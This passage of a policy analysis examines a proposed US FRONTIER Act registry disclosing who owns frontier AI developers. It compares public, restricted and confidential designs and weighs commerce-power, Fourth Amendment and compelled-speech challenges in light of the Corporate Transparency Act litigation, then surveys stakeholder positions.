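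| Public list, owners known only to government | See who has filed | Learn of new entrants | See everything, with few corrections | Must break into government files |
| Public list, owners on showing a legitimate interest | See owners after applying | Learn of new entrants; owners only if somebody publishes them | See everything, and get some corrections | Must lie on an application or break in |
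| Wholly confidential list | See nothing | See nothing | See everything, with no outside check | Must break into government files |

Publishing the owners' names would let outsiders find mistakes, which was the main strength of Britain's open register. Most of the harm would be small. Holders of more than 5 percent of a listed company's voting shares already have to identify themselves publicly, and this seems to cause them few problems. The less obvious risk is to security. A fund that owns 6 percent of a developer may receive confidential plans, and a hacker might find the fund's email much easier to break into than the developer's. A dishonest caller could also use a real investor's name to win an employee's trust.

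If owners were disclosed only to the government, the public could still check whether a developer had filed, and business customers would get most of what they need. But officials would have to find errors without the public's help, and the FRONTIER Act doesn't let them demand the share ledger. On the narrower reading of the bill, the list of owners would be both secret and impossible for officials to verify, which is probably the worst combination. Congress should either make the list public or give somebody the power to verify it.

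The European approach limits access to people who can show a legitimate interest, which protects private individuals while still letting investigators consult the register. It suits a register with millions of entries better than one with ten. American officials would have to decide who counted as a journalist, which they are rightly nervous about doing. The rules would also have to recognise research on national security and competition, not only money laundering, as a legitimate interest. Once an approved reader published a name, restricting access would no longer protect it.

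The FDA's food registry is a precedent for a wholly confidential list. Congress exempted both the list of factories and their registration documents from the Freedom of Information Act. Secrecy makes sense for thousands of obscure warehouses that terrorists might want to locate, but much less for companies whose head offices appear on any online map. It would at least let a young laboratory hide from rivals that it had started a very large training run. But outsiders could not tell whether the registry was working, as happened with the reports collected under President Biden's order.

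A mixed design would probably be better than any of these. The government could publish the names of developers and their institutional owners, but withhold individuals' names unless they were already public or an applicant showed a good reason to see them. The public registry would then list all of OpenAI's known owners, but not a private person who owned 5 percent of a smaller developer.

### Does Congress have the power, and is a filing a search?

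Opponents of the Corporate Transparency Act (CTA) argued for years that Congress had no power to make companies name their owners. A small-business group, National Small Business United, and one of its members, Isaac Winkles, sued the Treasury in Alabama. In 2024 the district court agreed with them that Congress had regulated the "non-commercial act of incorporation", according to Thomson Reuters' *11th Circuit Upholds Corporate Transparency Act* (2025). Congress can regulate interstate commerce, but a company exists once a state accepts its papers, even if it never sells anything. The court did not decide the plaintiffs' other constitutional claims (Orrick, 2026).

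On appeal, the group called the law an overbroad "dragnet", and an organisation tied to the Koch family argued that it intruded on the states' role in registering companies. Several lawmakers called it a "garden-variety" use of Congress's powers. Law360's *National Small Business United, et al v. U.S. Department of the Treasury* lists all three briefs.

The Eleventh Circuit upheld the Corporate Transparency Act (CTA) on December 16, 2025. According to Cranfill Sumner's *The Eleventh Circuit Upholds the CTA, But the Compliance Picture Remains Unsettled*, the judges reasoned that the CTA governs how companies operate after they are formed and limits anonymous corporate activity. They also reasoned that Congress could rationally think such activity, taken together nationwide, affected interstate commerce. WICPA's *Corporate Transparency Act, source of BOI reporting mandate, held constitutional*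 (2025) quotes the court's view that a law "directed at the ownership and maintenance of corporations" regulates economic activity.

Bloomberg Government's *Corporate Transparency Act Block Lifted After Trump Rule Shakeup* (2025) reports that the decision lifted an order protecting the group's members from enforcement and sent the case back to Alabama. The decision changed little for most companies because the Treasury had already exempted domestic ones by rule, and Greenberg Traurig's *CTA UPDATE* explains that the ruling did not change that exemption. Holland & Knight (2025) thought the ruling could still have a significant effect on anti-money-laundering rules more broadly.

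An AI registry would be much easier to defend on this point. The CTA covered dormant shell companies, while the FRONTIER Act covers businesses that have spent $1 billion on AI and taken in more than $50 million. Even the Alabama judge's reasoning would do little to help such a company. New York doesn't need to rely on the commerce power. A developer could argue that the state was burdening interstate commerce, but *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made that argument harder to win against a law that treats local and outside companies alike.

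Courts at first disagreed about whether the CTA violated the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. In March 2025 a federal judge in Michigan ruled that it did, because it collected personal details from millions of people who weren't suspected of wrongdoing. The Eleventh Circuit rejected the same claim in December. That case was a facial challenge, meaning it attacked the law as a whole, so individual owners may still be able to sue over how officials apply the law to them.

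In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court allowed agencies to demand reports from companies if the demand was within the agency's authority, reasonably definite and reasonably relevant to its work. The AI filing should pass this test fairly easily, because the FRONTIER Act would require roughly ten companies to submit a few names and no passports. The least definite part is the undefined term "beneficially own", which is another reason to define it.

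Giving officials the power to inspect a developer's share ledger would need more care. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to any police officer who asked, because the hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they complied. A subpoena that the developer could contest in court would avoid the problem.

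### Would a filing be compelled speech?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts usually examine compelled statements very closely, but they are more lenient when the government requires a business to disclose facts. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state can require a company to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services if the requirement reasonably serves a legitimate purpose and isn't unduly burdensome. Lawyers still argue about how far this rule applies beyond advertising.

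Courts have blocked parts of disclosure laws that required online platforms to make judgements. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and policed hate speech, extremism and misinformation. The court thought the law made them take positions on contested political questions. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), it blocked a requirement to assess how online services might expose children to harmful material. Frontier developers could challenge a requirement to report on catastrophic risk on similar grounds, because they would have to give their opinion about what is dangerous. The government would answer that whether a model helps people build biological weapons is a less political question than what counts as hate speech.

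Requirements to report facts have done better in court. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit temporarily blocked a California law on reporting climate-related financial risks, but left in place a companion law on reporting greenhouse gas emissions. The court gave no reasons, so the order is only weak evidence that judges view factual reporting more favorably. Elon Musk's xAI has challenged another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. A federal judge refused to block it in March 2026, partly because it requires facts about the data rather than the company's opinions.

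An ownership filing is on the safer side of this line. Whether a fund owns 6 percent of a developer is a matter of fact, and the developer takes no position on anything controversial by naming it. Deciding who counts as a beneficial owner takes some legal judgement, but so does completing a tax return. The closest precedent is *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), in which the federal appeals court in Washington rejected an investment manager's claim that reporting its holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission was compelled speech. The court emphasised that the Commission was the report's only audience, and it did not rule on objections to publication. A registry that kept the owners confidential would therefore be the easiest to defend. Publishing them would probably survive a challenge too, because in *American Meat Institute v. USDA* (2014) the same court upheld labels telling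 shoppers which country their meat came from.

Challengers would get more help from *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities give its attorney general the names of their large donors. The Court ruled this way because the requirement could discourage people from joining together for a cause, and because the state collected names from tens of thousands of charities but seldom used them in investigations. Buying shares for profit is very different from supporting a cause, and the federal registry would cover only ten companies. Still, the government should be able to explain why it needs the names, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors have not done so. A short statement of purpose in the bill would strengthen the government's position considerably.

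xAI also argued that California was unconstitutionally taking its trade secrets without compensation, and a developer might say the same about publishing its shareholder list. Under *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), that claim is weak if the company handed over the information knowing that the government might publish it. The form should therefore tell filers which parts the government will publish.

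If a court struck down the bill's risk-report requirement, the registry would probably stay in force, since judges normally remove only the invalid part of a law. Developers could then have to register but have few other duties under the law. The preemption clause might also stay in force and prevent states from requiring their own reports.

### Where developers, trade groups and campaigners stand

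Almost everyone with a public position on the FRONTIER Act has talked about something other than the registry. Trahan's office quoted nine organisations praising the bill. None of those passages mentions registration or owners, but they are short, and the groups may still have a view. Charlie Bullock, who had thought the June draft net-negative, called the new version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction." Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment liked the prospect of "actual insight into labs-as-entities". An ownership filing would arguably provide that, but he was discussing outside evaluation.

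Others gave more qualified support. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, summarized its position in the title of *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). Public Knowledge, a consumer group, opposed the June draft because of its preemption clause but backed the July bill as "the best proposal (so far)", according to *ICYMI* from Rep. Trahan's office. That account attributes the change to the narrower preemption clause and does not mention the registry.

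Preemption has also driven most of the opposition. Hendrix reports that Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the country's largest federation of unions, scrutinised that part of the June draft. Broadband Breakfast reports that 203 state lawmakers in 42 states signed a letter against it because they feared technology companies would "weaponize" the clause in court. It also reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center has fought every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025, including a proposed Federal Trade Commission policy statement. All of these groups presumably want New York's ownership filing to survive, but none appears to have argued for it specifically.

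Two trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the June draft. That draft had no registry, so their support is weak evidence of whether they would accept one. CCIA was not among the nine organisations praising the July bill. Its president, Matt Schruers, has warned that an "overly restrictive" federal law "not calibrated for risk" could "invite legal challenge", but he was responding to a White House framework from March, not to section 4(k).

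Anthropic has gone further than other developers and circulated its own bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework behind the draft would cover developers of very large models if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. A laboratory with no revenue could therefore qualify through its spending, which it could not do under the FRONTIER Act. Outside evaluators would have to register with the Commerce Department, but the law firm's summary mentions no registry of developers and no disclosure of owners. Self-interest probably doesn't explain the omission, because Anthropic is now publicly listed and would have no owners to disclose.

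Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said in September that disclosure, transparency and outside audits already had support from both large developers and safety advocates. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports the remark but doesn't name the developers, and Liccardo most likely meant disclosures about safety. Section 4(k) appears to have received little close attention apart from the proposal to extend registration to smaller developers.

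The silence may only mean that the duty costs little to comply with and that companies have larger concerns. With no organised opposition, the ownership clause could easily survive Trahan's redraft. But nobody has defended it much either, so a negotiator who needed a concession could give it up with little resistance.
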